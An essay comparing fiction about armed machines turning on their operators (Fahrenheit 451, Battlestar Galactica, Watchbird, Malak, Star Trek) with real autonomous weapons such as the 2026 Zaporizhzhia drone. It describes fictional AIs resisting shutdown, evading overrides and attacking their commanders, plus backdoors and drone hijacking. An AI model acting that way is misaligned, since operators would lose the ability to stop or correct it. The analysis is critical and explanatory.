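# Fiction about military robots that turn against their operators, and how its premises compare with real autonomous weapons

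## Autonomous weapons and how to test a story against them

Some science fiction is about armed machines, built for an army or a police force, that turn against the people who field them. Such stories go back at least to 1920, when the Czech writer Karel Čapek published *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot". In it, governments arm manufactured workers as soldiers, and the workers then exterminate almost all of humanity. The most famous later example is James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), in which Skynet, a computer network built to defend the United States, starts a nuclear war. There are many others in novels, television series and games.

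A story belongs to the genre only if its machine carries weapons for an armed force and ends up targeting that force, one of its members or the public it serves. This excludes stories about a household android that kills its owner or an alien war machine, which was never on its victims' side.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

UN talks on autonomous weapons have run for more than a decade without settling what the term means, so many writers use the definition in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The directive, first issued in 2012, governs how the American military develops and uses such systems. Since its 2023 revision, it has defined an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Here "engage" means attack, and the operator is the person or force that activates, supervises or commands the weapon. Human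 Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision removed "human" from the 2012 phrase "human operator" but otherwise kept the definition.

A weapon can "select" a target under this definition without deliberating. In a typical design, software compares what a camera or radar receiver picks up with stored patterns and steers the weapon toward a match.

Specialists usually describe human control by a person's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person interrupts it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or interrupts the attack. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security) matches these phrases to the American categories. "In the loop" is roughly the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapon, which attacks only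 targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. "On the loop" is closest to its "operator-supervised" weapon. The Pentagon's revised definition of an autonomous weapon, which DefenseScoop (2023) quoted in full, includes supervised weapons that can attack without further input, even if a person can stop them.

| Weapon | What a person does | What the machine does | Human control |
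|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Steers it, picks the target, orders the attack | Carries the camera and the explosive | In the loop |
| Air-defence gun in automatic mode | Switches it on, watches, can stop it | Detects incoming missiles and fires at them | On the loop |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Launches it towards an area | Waits overhead, finds a radar signal, dives on it | Out of the loop |
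| Mine | Lays and arms it | Explodes when something sets it off | Out of the loop |

A mine fits the literal definition, since nobody intervenes between arming and explosion. But it doesn't search for or compare anything, and the directive excludes mines from its scope. Mines are still worth keeping on the scale because a minefield can kill the soldiers who laid it, even though mines have no intelligence.

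Air-defence guns can fire without a person approving each shot because missiles arrive too quickly for that. In an earlier version of its directive on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against very fast or massed attacks, but barred them from selecting people as targets.

Loitering munitions, drones that wait over an area for a target, vary in how much human control they need. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar transmitters by itself, so Just Security counts it as arguably autonomous already. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 needed a human pilot until the final dive. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has advertised it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that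 in practice the operator makes the final call on each attack, which puts a human in the loop. The level of control is partly the owner's choice and can be changed. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that American officials keep citing a rule requiring a human in the loop, when no such rule exists.

Outsiders can seldom tell from a weapon itself how much control its operator has. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to any operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

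### What such weapons can do in late 2026

Much of the recent public evidence comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the think tank CSIS reported that autonomy was partial and most advanced in aircraft, and that people still decided on attacks. Usually, an operator picks a target on a screen, and machine vision tracks it for the last stretch of the flight. This is useful where the enemy jams radio signals. NDTV, carrying an Associated Press interview with the head of Ukraine's military AI centre, reported that many newer systems stay locked on a target despite jamming.

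A Russian attack on 6 July 2026 appears to have gone a step further. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, about six Molniya drones flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed three civilians. Investigators think an operator programmed the route to the station, and the drone's software then chose the final target, probably propane tanks, from categories its developers had trained it to recognise. As evidence, they note that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none was transmitting. The drones also carried small Nvidia computers costing a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view its stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of target.

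The drone missed its target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

This is good evidence, with some gaps. The findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one used in the deadly attack. The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody could have approved or stopped the attack in its last minutes. The account of how the software chose its target depends on the experts' reading of the code.

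Ukraine has been testing target-selecting systems in Crimea, with no reported deaths. The Ukrainian site Frontliner reports in *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* that in October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a Russian V2U, a strike drone that also selects its own targets. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* found Ukrainian developers cautious about defences that rely entirely on AI. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, says that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years but has not arrived.

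A year before the Zaporizhzhia strike, Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, judged that weapons completely beyond human control were largely a conceptual possibility. The strike weakens that judgement less than it first seems to. Nobody was in or on the loop in the last minutes of the attack, when the drone made its final approach, but people had chosen the petrol station, loaded the map and trained the software. The machines in the stories usually escape human control much more fully, so testing a story means checking how they do it.

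### Four ways a story turns the machine

A premise, in what follows, is the event or mechanism by which a story sets the machine against its operator. Four of them cover most of the genre:

- Capture and reprogramming. An outsider gains control of the weapon, or somebody changes its software or settings so that it serves another master or picks other targets. The machine works as well as ever.
- Orders followed too far. The machine does what its instructions literally require, and the instructions were bad. Think of a sentry gun told to fire on anything that moves after dark, and a patrol coming home late.
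- Coordination without command. Many machines adjust to one another, and the group does something that nobody programmed any single machine to do.
- Rebellion. The machine forms an aim of its own and knowingly acts on it against its operator. Skynet is the standard example.

Stories mix these freely. For instance, a network may rebel and then reprogram other weapons, in which case each step needs its own check.

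The Pentagon's 2012 directive also listed causes of failure, including human error, lost communications, coding errors, enemy cyber attacks and infiltration of the supply chain, as the Federation of American Scientists reported when it came out. The list plainly covers capture and reprogramming, and bad instructions fall under human error. It doesn't mention rebellion, but it is open-ended, so the omission proves little.

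### Four questions and three grades

To compare a premise with real weapons, it helps to break it into parts and ask of each story:

1. What turns the machine? This is the event itself: an edited file, a careless order, a new aim.
2. What abilities does the machine need? Recognising a tank is one thing. Working out that the general intends to switch it off is another.
3. What opening does the turn need? Somebody has to have left a radio link unprotected, or connected the machine to the missiles.
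4. Why can nobody stop it? The stories often say least here, and without an answer the plot would end with someone pulling out the battery.

Each answer then gets one of three grades. "Seen in service" means a weapon in actual use has done it or suffered it. "Shown in tests" means it has happened in a trial, an exercise or a laboratory experiment. "Not shown" means no public evidence of either kind exists. It does not mean "impossible", because armies keep secrets and grades can quickly go out of date, as the Zaporizhzhia strike showed.

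Each of the four answers gets its own grade, because a story can be sound on one point and fanciful on the next. A premise needs all four answers to hold together, so it is only as plausible as the weakest answer the plot requires. Many fictional machines have extravagant bodies or senses that the plot could do without, and these don't make the premise less plausible.

### A worked example: the Mechanical Hound

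Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451* (1953) takes place in a future America where "firemen" burn books. Their firehouse has a Mechanical Hound, an eight-legged machine that tracks people by their body chemistry and injects them with a steel needle. When Guy Montag, a fireman who has been hiding books, touches the Hound, it growls at him.

Montag tells his captain, Beatty, that the Hound doesn't like him. Beatty answers that it has no likes or dislikes and only follows the course people set for it. Montag replies that the chemical profiles of all the staff are on file in the building, so anyone could have entered part of his into the Hound's memory, enough to make it growl but not attack. Beatty promises to have technicians look at it. Bradbury never shows the tampering. Much later, Beatty says he sent the Hound to Montag's house as a hint. That makes Beatty the obvious suspect, but it doesn't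 prove he caused the growl.

If Montag is right, the Hound turns because an insider changes its target settings. Loading a target into a weapon is routine, and whoever launched the Zaporizhzhia drones did it, but nothing in the evidence from that case resembles a colleague secretly loading the wrong target. The answer remains "not shown" unless the record of captured and hijacked drones includes such a case.

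Software that finds a type of target from stored patterns has been seen in service, but no machine has been shown to follow one particular person through a city by body chemistry. The Hound's sense of smell may be an extravagant detail, since a camera that recognised Montag's face would serve the plot equally well, but a weapon that tracked people this way would need separate evidence.

As for the opening, the firehouse leaves both the profiles and the Hound within reach of anyone on shift. A Russian drone in service had a similar weakness. Ukrainian experts could read its targeting data because nobody had encrypted it. It is unclear from the published accounts whether they could also have altered the data and sent the drone back.

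The last answer differs from the others because people can stop the Hound. Montag kills Beatty, the Hound attacks, and Montag burns it with a flamethrower. The authorities fly in a second Hound, which loses Montag's scent at a river and then kills a passer-by for the television cameras. The people in charge want a body, so they don't call it off. A drone without an antenna can't be recalled because it can't receive the order. This has been seen in service, but it is not what happens in Bradbury's story.

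The Hound therefore belongs with capture and reprogramming rather than rebellion, and its weak point is the act of tampering. Beatty's description of it would also fit the Zaporizhzhia drone.

### The objection that fiction is not a forecast

Teresa Heffernan, a professor of English at Saint Mary's University in Halifax, Canada, thinks that comparisons between fictional robots and real weapons are flawed from the start. Heffernan argues this in a chapter of the collection that Bächle and Bareis edited.

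Heffernan reads fictional robots as figures for asking what it means to be human. In this reading, human beings reduced to machines destroy the world in *R.U.R.* and Cameron's *Terminator* films, a point that a literal interpretation misses. Heffernan argues that talk of fictional weapons becoming real also encourages people to credit software with minds and decisions, and draws attention away from the arms trade, the companies and the governments that produce the weapons. Heffernan criticizes those who dismiss the films as much as those who invoke them. A general who warns of "a Terminator without a conscience" and a computer scientist who calls the Terminator unrealistic both treat a metaphor as a piece of equipment. Novelists don't claim to predict, and Heffernan quotes the American writer Octavia Butler, who said that she had only looked at problems people were neglecting and given them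 about thirty years to grow.

Most of this seems right about what the stories mean, and it rules out scoring a novel by how much of it came true. But we can still ask how the machine in the novel works. Heffernan usefully does this when it suits the argument that the films never present their machines as intelligent. The chapter cites the machines' reliance on motion tracking and facial recognition, and a line of dialogue calling some of them "not too bright".

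Generals and reporters do take these stories literally. One response is to tell them to stop, and another is to show them which steps in the story have a counterpart in a real weapon and which have none. The second can also lead back to the people Heffernan wants in view. For example, nobody could stop the Zaporizhzhia drone because someone had sent it out without an antenna.

The objection still holds on one point, because a story could be graded "not shown" on all four questions and still accurately portray the society that built the machine. Montag is afraid in the firehouse because his colleagues may be informing on him, which has nothing to do with how the Hound's sensors are graded.

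## Stories in which an enemy captures or reprograms the machines

Montag suspects a colleague of tampering with the Hound, but in other stories an enemy does the tampering, often to many machines at once. The enemy gains control through a part or program that the victims installed themselves, through the link that carries orders to the machines, or by capturing and altering a single machine. The method largely determines how many machines the enemy controls and how hard it is to get them back.

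### Flaws that arrive with the equipment

The 2003 television remake of *Battlestar Galactica* opens with a surprise attack by the Cylons that destroys nearly all of humanity's warships. The Cylons are robots that once served as soldiers, rebelled, and stayed away for forty years after an armistice. Ronald D. Moore's *Battlestar Galactica Series Bible* (2003), a guide for the show's writers, explains how the fleet became vulnerable. In the first war the Cylons learned to break into human computers, so the humans gave up networking, which Moore defines as computers' ability to share data. They built the battlestars, large warships that carry fighters, around independent computers no more advanced than an Apple II.

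This rule weakened in peacetime. Gaius Baltar, a computer scientist too young to remember the war, thought it shortsighted, and the Defence Ministry eventually asked him to help bring computer systems back into the fleet. For almost two years his lover, a Cylon who claimed to represent a company interested in defence contracts, gave him ideas that he passed off as his own. She also encouraged him to push the ministry towards more networking, and he gave her access to secret information about the defences.

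Together they wrote the navigation program that led to the humans' defeat. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Command Navigation Program*, a fan-written article that cites the episodes, it was an operating system that ran on the fighters and in the navigation computers of almost every battlestar. The lover had put backdoors (hidden ways to gain access) in it. When the Cylon fleet arrives, it transmits a command that makes the ships shut down.

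None of these ships fires on its own side. The Cylons only shut them down, which is much easier than taking them over. They need to send one message that the ships will accept, and don't have to see through the ships' sensors, aim the guns or keep the crews from interfering. The hard part came earlier, when their agent had to win the trust of the one man whose software was installed throughout the fleet.

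In *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel by the defence writers P. W. Singer and August Cole, the flaw is in hardware rather than software. A future China under a junta called the Directorate attacks American forces in the Pacific and occupies Hawaii. Before the attack, American contractors had unwittingly bought sabotaged Chinese processors for their weapons, including the F-35 fighter.

Reviewers of *Ghost Fleet* differ over what the chips do. Jason Begley, an Australian air force officer writing for the Williams Foundation (2016), says hidden code makes the F-35 emit a signal that guides missiles to it, which cancels its stealth. Darby Stratford's *Review Ghost Fleet* (2016), published in a CIA journal, says the malware disables American communications and weapons generally. Small Wars Journal's *Ghost Fleet* (2015) describes hackers taking control of the processors and disabling the aircraft.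 Begley's version is the most specific and the easiest to believe, because the chip only has to make the plane visible. None of the three describes an F-35 attacking Americans.

Saboteurs who alter a chip's design need to know years ahead which chips a contractor will buy, get the altered chip past every inspection, and have a way to activate it on the right day. If they succeed, every aircraft with the chip becomes vulnerable at the same time.

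Repairs are also harder in the novel than in *Battlestar Galactica*, where Baltar has an officer purge his program from the Galactica's mainframe and the surviving fighters go back to older software. Chips can't be deleted, so the Americans in the novel have to salvage old processors and bring retired ships and aircraft back into service.

Singer and Cole supported their story with nearly 400 endnotes, and Begley thinks their research shows that the events are at least possible. The notes are better evidence for the separate technologies than for all of them working together on one chosen morning. In *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*, Singer and Cole (2025) argued that America's supply chain was still insecure and pointed to Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two hacking campaigns led by China. Those campaigns broke into networks, so they support Singer and Cole's general worry about cyberattacks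 more than their story of a sabotaged chip.

### The old ship that survives

The Galactica, an old ship about to become a museum, survives the Cylon attack. The usual explanation is that its commander, William Adama, never allowed networked computers aboard. *Taking a Page From Sci-Fi* (The Diplomat, 2012) presents this as a warning about "network-centric warfare", which the US Navy had been promoting for two decades. The title of *Ghost Fleet* refers to a reserve fleet of rusty warships that carry out a similar rescue, signaling to one another with lights.

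The isolation of the Galactica's computers gets more credit than it deserves, though. Keeping computers apart stops an infection from spreading between them, but it doesn't protect a computer if someone installs the bad program by hand. The Galactica had received Baltar's program, but nobody had loaded it into the navigation computer. Its newest squadron of fighters did have the program, and two Cylon craft wiped the squadron out, even though the fighters were based on an unnetworked ship. Battlestar Wiki's *Colonial Defense Mainframe* attributes the survival of another battlestar, the Pegasus, to luck, because the ship's computers were offline while it was in dock.

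Isolating the computers also slows the crew's work. Moore's guide for writers has officers read out long checklists while crew members flip switches, and has people do the calculations. Early in the second season, this becomes too slow when the Galactica is separated from the rest of its fleet after a jump through space. Colonel Tigh, commanding while Adama is in surgery, has the computers networked to work out the way back. An officer protects them with five layers of software defences and disconnects the network as the last layer fails.

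A virus gets in anyway. Over the following weeks it tests the ship for weaknesses until, according to Battlestar Wiki, it could let out the air and kill the crew, or fire the ship's guns at the civilian vessels the ship protects. Here the series comes closest to showing a weapon turned on its own side, and this takes much more preparation than the shutdown did. To remove the virus, the crew must erase every hard drive and reload from backups made before the war, which leaves the ship defenceless for several minutes. A Cylon prisoner who is helping the crew saves them by sending an altered virus back to the attackers, which disables their fighters because the Cylons' machines have the same weakness as the humans'.

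A reader calling himself Warlock complained under the Small Wars Journal review of Singer and Cole's novel that the book changes its rules to suit the plot. The Directorate can strike aircraft carriers precisely but can't find a group of old ships. Its cyber attacks cripple piloted aircraft, yet American drones, which depend entirely on processors and data links, keep working. The complaint seems fair, though an author could explain the drones by giving them chips that hadn't been tampered with. Singer and Cole don't want readers to conclude that old equipment is best. They say they are "not Luddites" and that the lesson is to find a balance.

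With an autonomous weapon, it is harder to block hijackers and still let operators send commands. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no antenna, so neither a hijacker nor its own side could send it commands. The Galactica can safely ignore outside signals because the crew on board can change their minds.

### Seizing the link that carries orders

In several stories from the early 2010s, when American drone strikes were often in the news, a villain takes over remote-controlled weapons and immediately uses them. In *Iron Man 2* (2010), the arms maker Justin Hammer breaks a Russian physicist, Ivan Vanko, out of prison to build armoured suits that will rival those of the inventor Tony Stark. Vanko builds drones instead. Hammer shows them off at a public exhibition, where Stark's friend James Rhodes, an Air Force officer, leads them in an armoured suit that Stark made. The government had taken the suit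 from Stark and Hammer had added the weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *War Machine is loaded for 'off the leash' destruction* (2010). Vanko then takes remote control of all the drones and the suit, with Rhodes still inside it, and attacks Stark.

Being the contractor helps Vanko greatly, because he designed the drones, had access to the suit, and has locked Hammer's technicians out of their own system. He controls the suit until the agent Natasha Romanoff gets into the software at Hammer's factory and returns control to Rhodes. Vanko keeps control of the drones, and Stark and Rhodes have to fight them.

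In the video game *Call of Duty: Black Ops II* (2012), Raul Menendez, a Nicaraguan arms dealer who leads a worldwide populist movement, hijacks the entire American drone fleet. He lets American forces capture him in 2025 and take him aboard an aircraft carrier, where a traitor among his captors helps him reach the ship's command system. He takes control of the drones by plugging in a device that can break into practically any computer. He sends drones to attack Los Angeles, where world leaders are meeting, and later makes the fleet destroy itself.

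Menendez has to be physically present in one room, which is plausible because attacking a system from inside is usually easier than breaking its encryption from a distance. The rest of the attack depends on the device, whose fictional rare element and enormous computing power replace the knowledge Menendez would otherwise need about each type of drone. The plot also assumes that a single ship can give orders to every drone the country owns.

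In *24: Live Another Day* (2014), a television series set in London, a hacker has built a device that overrides the controls of American drones. During a test, the device takes over a drone above Afghanistan, and the drone kills allied soldiers while its pilot, Chris Tanner, struggles with controls that no longer respond. His superiors blame him. Margot Al-Harazi, the widow of a terrorist leader, then uses the device to take control of a handful of armed drones and threatens to bomb London unless the American president gives himself up.

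Al-Harazi's people have to fly the stolen drones themselves, watching video and choosing when to fire, and this makes them vulnerable too. The president's side feeds them looped footage of him, so they fire at a stadium he has already left. Believing him dead, Al-Harazi starts crashing the drones into the sea as she had promised, then discovers the trick and keeps the last one. The series' hero, Jack Bauer, storms her hideout and uses her controls to steer its missile into the water.

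To hijack a real drone, an attacker would need a transmitter that can reach the aircraft, messages in the right format, any secret keys that prove the messages are genuine, and a way to keep the real pilot from taking back control. Jamming, which blocks a signal, achieves only part of this. A drone that has lost its link may circle, fly home or crash, but the attacker still can't aim it. None of the three stories explains how the attacker gets from interrupting the operator to replacing him, though *24* does at least show that somebody then has to do the operator's job.

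### Altering a single machine

Someone with physical possession of a robot can reprogram it without a radio link, but has to start with one machine. In the Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), released in Hindi as *Robot*, the scientist Vaseegaran builds an android called Chitti for the Indian army. After Vaseegaran gives it emotions, Chitti falls in love with his girlfriend and ruins its demonstration to the generals. Vaseegaran chops it to pieces and throws it away. His former teacher, Bohra, who has been trying to sell robots to terrorists, recovers the parts, rebuilds Chitti and fits a red chip that makes it destructive.

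With the chip installed, Chitti kills Bohra, makes an army of hundreds of copies of itself and fights the police and soldiers who come to stop it. Reprogramming by an enemy thus leads to something like rebellion. Vaseegaran stops the machines by reaching the control panel inside Chitti, ordering the copies to destroy themselves and pulling out the red chip. At Vaseegaran's trial, Chitti shows the court a recording of Bohra installing it. In *24*, data from Tanner's drone similarly proves that someone else was flying it. In both plots, the wrong person would have taken the blame if the hijacker had erased the machine's record.

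James Cameron's *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) reverses the usual sides by having human fighters capture and reprogram a Terminator operated by Skynet, the network at war with humanity. They send it back in time to protect their leader, John Connor, as a boy. It obeys John, even when he forbids it to kill people and it has to shoot guards in the legs instead.

The film never shows how the fighters changed the Terminator's mission, but a scene in the longer version suggests how they could have got access. John and his mother open the Terminator's head, take out its processor and reset a switch so that it can learn. The Terminator explains that Skynet sets the switch to "read-only" when it sends machines out alone. Skynet evidently expected that its weapons might change in the field, but the precaution only works until someone reaches the processor. Nobody ever reverses the fighters' reprogramming,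 and the Terminator finally has itself lowered into molten steel so that no one can use its parts.

Martha Wells's novella *All Systems Red* (2017), the first of her Murderbot stories, distinguishes losing control of a machine from being attacked by it, which most of these plots treat as the same thing. Its narrator is a SecUnit, an armed guard made of machine parts and cloned human tissue. The story is at the edge of the genre because the SecUnit is rented to survey teams by a company rather than used by an army. Each SecUnit contains a governor module that punishes disobedience. The narrator has hacked its own module and is free to disobey, but it mostly watches television serials and continues to protect its clients.

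Outsiders can take control of a SecUnit by plugging an override module into its data port to load new orders. A rival expedition uses these modules to make another team's SecUnits slaughter the people they were guarding. One of those units then fits a module to the narrator. The orders take time to load, so the narrator can warn its clients, and it shoots itself to keep from killing them. The clients remove the module and repair the narrator. The 2025 television version keeps this episode.

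Wells's attackers have to know the SecUnit's design and get within arm's reach of it, and each module turns one unit. They speed this up by using the first units they capture to capture others. In a later novella, *Artificial Condition* (2018), malware from a rival mining operation is revealed to have caused a massacre at a mine in which the narrator took part. The narrator had broken its governor because it was afraid of killing again.

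### Where the plots take short cuts

Most of these stories depend on a single point of failure, a part whose loss brings down everything else. This is realistic for shared software and chips. Armed forces save money and training by buying one design in quantity, but a flaw in that design is then present in every unit. A single command post that can redirect every weapon in the country is much less plausible. Separate keys and control stations would have limited Menendez to a few drones, and the game gives no reason why the Americans lacked them.

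The Cylons and the Directorate are wise to hold back and strike everywhere at once, because a hidden flaw loses much of its value after its first use, when the victims start looking for it. But a simultaneous strike can only switch things off or expose them. To steer a fleet, they would need to watch the video and make the choices for every machine in it, as Al-Harazi's small team does for a few drones.

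Autonomy would make captured drones easier to use. If a drone can find targets by itself, its captor doesn't need a pilot for each one and could change the list of targets and release the machines. The plot of *Black Ops II* relies on something like this when a stolen fleet attacks a city. Weapons that need less supervision from their owners would also need less from a thief, so protecting the target list becomes as important as protecting the radio link.

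The stories leave out the thief's need to refuel and rearm the drones. The drones' ground crews work for the other side, so a thief without an airfield could use a stolen fleet for only one flight.

These villains act on personal grievances. Vanko blames Stark's family for his father's ruin, Menendez blames the Americans for what happened to his sister, and Al-Harazi's husband died in a drone strike. Their grievances lead them to announce themselves, which gives the hero someone to look for. Al-Harazi even puts her demands in a video. A real intelligence service with access to an enemy's drones would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and might use it for years just to watch their camera feeds.

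## Stories in which the machines follow their orders too far

In another group of stories, the trouble comes from the machine's orders rather than from tampering. Engineers call this kind of bad order a misspecified objective, which is an instruction or score that a machine can satisfy in a way its author did not want.

The sentry gun that fires on a friendly patrol returning late could have any of three faults. If its orders are to fire on anything that moves, the target is defined too broadly, and even a gun that works perfectly would kill the patrol. If its orders are to fire on intruders, the definition is fine but the gun has misidentified the patrol. If the patrol radios the base and nobody there can switch the gun off, the stop command is missing or doesn't work, so the shooting continues whichever of the first two faults started it.

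### A definition of murder that keeps growing

In Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird*, which *Galaxy* magazine published in February 1953, the American government puts flying machines over every town to prevent murder. A watchbird detects the unusual brain waves and gland secretions of a person about to kill, then dives and stuns that person with an electric shock. Some killers don't show these signs, so a simple version would stop only about 70 percent of murders. To stop the rest, the designers add learning circuits, and each watchbird instantly shares what it learns with all the others.

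Gelsen, one of the seven manufacturers, is uneasy about the learning circuits. His chief engineer, Macintyre, reassures him by listing the five conditions built into the machines:

1. Their purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another.
3. Most murderers show certain chemical and electrical changes.
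4. Some murderers don't.
5. The machines can find those by looking for data that fit condition two.

Macintyre considers this foolproof. But condition two doesn't mention human beings or lawful killing, and condition five requires the machines to look for more things that fit condition two.

The watchbirds do well at first. One stuns a robber who is about to shoot a grocer, and another kills a hired gunman who feels nothing and so gives off no signs. Violent crime falls by half, then by half again. Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker. Gelsen, who never liked that business, suggests that the meat packers mechanise. Soon the machines stop an execution, a farmer whipping his horse, and hunters and fishermen. An old man with a weak heart dies when a watchbird shocks him for stalking a fly, and a patient dies on the operating table because a watchbird has driven the surgeon away.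 All of the acts they stop fit the definition as written, so the machines have not made a mistake yet.

The government orders a shutdown, but the watchbirds have no central control, so engineers can only switch them off one at a time, when the machines come in for a weekly check. After one company has turned off about a quarter of its machines, the rest conclude that watchbirds are living organisms too, since nobody told them otherwise, and that switching one off is therefore murder. They knock out an engineer who tries it, and they stop coming in, because the order to protect life outranks the order to return for repairs. Sheckley insists that they have no consciousness or fear; they defend themselves because their definition of a living organism includes them.

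The watchbirds reason that if they are alive, so are cars, and they forbid drivers to turn off the ignition. They go on to protect radios and finally the Earth itself, so farmers can't plough. They ignore the famine that follows because they look only for acts, and starving someone is an omission. They also become deadlier. Their designers allowed them to kill a murderer if milder methods failed. Because they now count far more acts as murder, they conclude that stunning people has failed.

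Macintyre decides that the designers should have told the machines that some acts that look like murder are not. Gelsen replies that they would first have to know exactly what murder is, and that if they knew that, they wouldn't need watchbirds. His answer is good but goes too far, because people can agree that fishing isn't murder without agreeing on a theory of murder. A rule that covered only human victims would have saved the harvest, though the surgeon and the executioner would each have needed a separate exception.

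Gelsen proposes waiting for the watchbirds to wear out, which would happen within a year without repairs. The government instead orders Hawks, armoured machines that hunt watchbirds. Remote control would be too slow, so the Hawks control themselves, and to save time their builders leave out any circuits that would restrict them. In the last lines a Hawk discovers that there are other kinds of living organisms to kill. The builders have repeated the watchbirds' loose definition and lack of a stop command. But Gelsen's plan might have meant a year without crops, so building the Hawks was less foolish than the ending makes it look.

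The disaster in Sheckley's story depends on machines that keep learning in service and share what they learn. A weapon like the Zaporizhzhia drone can have a bad list of targets, but it doesn't learn new ones in service. The story also has a gap in its logic. Once the watchbirds count as living organisms, they are murderers under condition two, since they kill people, wolves and rabbits. Unless their permission to kill murderers exempts them, they should have started attacking one another.

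### A drone that turns on its commanders

The main character of Peter Watts's *Malak* (2010) is Azrael, an armed drone flying over Afghanistan in a future war. "Malak" is Arabic for angel, and Watts names the drones after angels and calls their base Heaven. In the first line, he describes Azrael as "smart but not awake".

Azrael marks friendly people and objects as Green, neutral ones as Blue and hostile ones as Red. A Blue who fires on a Green turns Red, and so does one who attacks other Blues, although the software classes fights involving fewer than six people as domestic and ignores them.

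Engineers then add code that predicts the civilian harm from each attack and compares the prediction with the result. At first, Azrael still attacks even when the predicted harm outweighs the value of the target. Over about two weeks it pools its results with those of three other drones, and its predictions come within 18 percent of the harm observed. It can then call off an attack unless its commanders overrule it.

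Azrael first uses this power against a vehicle that is jamming its signals from beside a medical tent. It counts 34 people, including seven under 120 centimetres tall, whom its software classes as harmless because of their height. It breaks off and reports unacceptable collateral damage. The commanders order it to attack anyway, and it does.

Azrael's commanders accept many of its refusals to attack and overrule others, but they never cancel an attack it has chosen to make. Azrael therefore learns to hesitate before refusing but never before attacking. It also learns to associate screams with high civilian harm and with strikes its commanders forced on it, and it begins trying to stop the screams.

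Later, Azrael traces a hacker's signal to a cave and sets the cave on fire. People come out burning and screaming, some of them child-sized. Azrael's software usually counts people with such injuries as dead while they are still screaming, so killing them adds nothing to its tally of harm. Azrael kills them in one pass, and headquarters doesn't respond. The engineers wanted fewer dead civilians, but they misspecified the drone's objective by giving it a count that doesn't rise when it shoots the wounded.

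The story ends after a battle in which some two or three hundred civilians die. Azrael has lost contact with its base, and it goes over its rules. It must call off an attack if the expected harm exceeds the expected gain, unless its commanders overrule it. Anyone who attacks Azrael is Red. Anyone who attacks six or more Blues is Red. The commanders' orders have led to attacks on Blues, and Azrael can't distinguish attacking from causing an attack or from overriding a refusal. The commanders are therefore Red. It flies home two metres above the ground, where it has never received an override, and readies a small nuclear bomb. (In 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a similar story about a simulated drone.)

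The law blog Opinio Juris, in *International Law and Literature* (2012), describes the plot as a drone, Azrael, applying very simple rules to complex situations. This is true, but the commanders' habits matter as much as the rules. If they had sometimes cancelled an attack, Azrael would have had less reason to link their orders with dead civilians. Its definition of an enemy is wrong because nobody exempted the chain of command. The commanders have a stop command but only ever use it to restart attacks.

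Two steps in the ending are doubtful. First, Azrael confuses "attacks" with "causes an attack". An ordinary program wouldn't do this unless somebody had written it in. A system that learns its own categories might, and Watts prepares for this by having the engineers test Azrael's answers without looking at how it reaches them. Second, Azrael did the shooting, so by the same logic it should also be Red. Watts leaves this unaddressed, much as Sheckley does with the watchbirds.

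Azrael's low flight also makes it harder to read the story as one about following orders too far, because it looks like a plan to escape them. Watts says that Azrael never knew it was working out where the overrides stopped. Without that remark the story would be about rebellion, and even with it the difference is slight.

### A war game and a dropped pistol

In the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), a new computer, the M-5, takes over the starship Enterprise with only twenty crew aboard. It wins a mock battle against two other ships without hurting anyone. Later, when four ships arrive for a larger war game, it fires at full power and kills hundreds of people.

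The M-5 is partly a rebel, and mistaking the exercise for a real attack doesn't fully explain its behavior. Such a mistake would resemble the misreadings that led American Patriot missile crews to shoot down allied aircraft in 2003. But Reactor's *The Ultimate Computer*, a detailed recap, includes two events that don't fit. The M-5 had already handled one drill correctly, and between the drills it went out of its way to destroy an unmanned freighter that wasn't part of any exercise. Memory Alpha, a fan-written *Star Trek* encyclopedia, says instead that the computer's instinct for self-preservation became dominant. Its inventor, Richard Daystrom, had copied his own mind into it. In the dialogue collected in TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*, he compares teaching a child to programming it with simple instructions, and says that a healthy mind eventually outgrows them.

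The failure of the stop command is easier to establish. Captain Kirk tries to disengage the computer, but nothing happens. The computer puts a force field around itself, and a crewman dies trying to disconnect it. When the officers try to bypass it, it reroutes its controls and sends false signals through the old lines.

Kirk finally stops the M-5 by arguing with it. It says it must survive to protect people, so he tells it to scan a ship whose crew it has killed. It concludes that it has committed murder and shuts itself down. The argument works only because the M-5 has Daystrom's conscience as well as his ambition, and it would have failed on a watchbird, which has no conscience.

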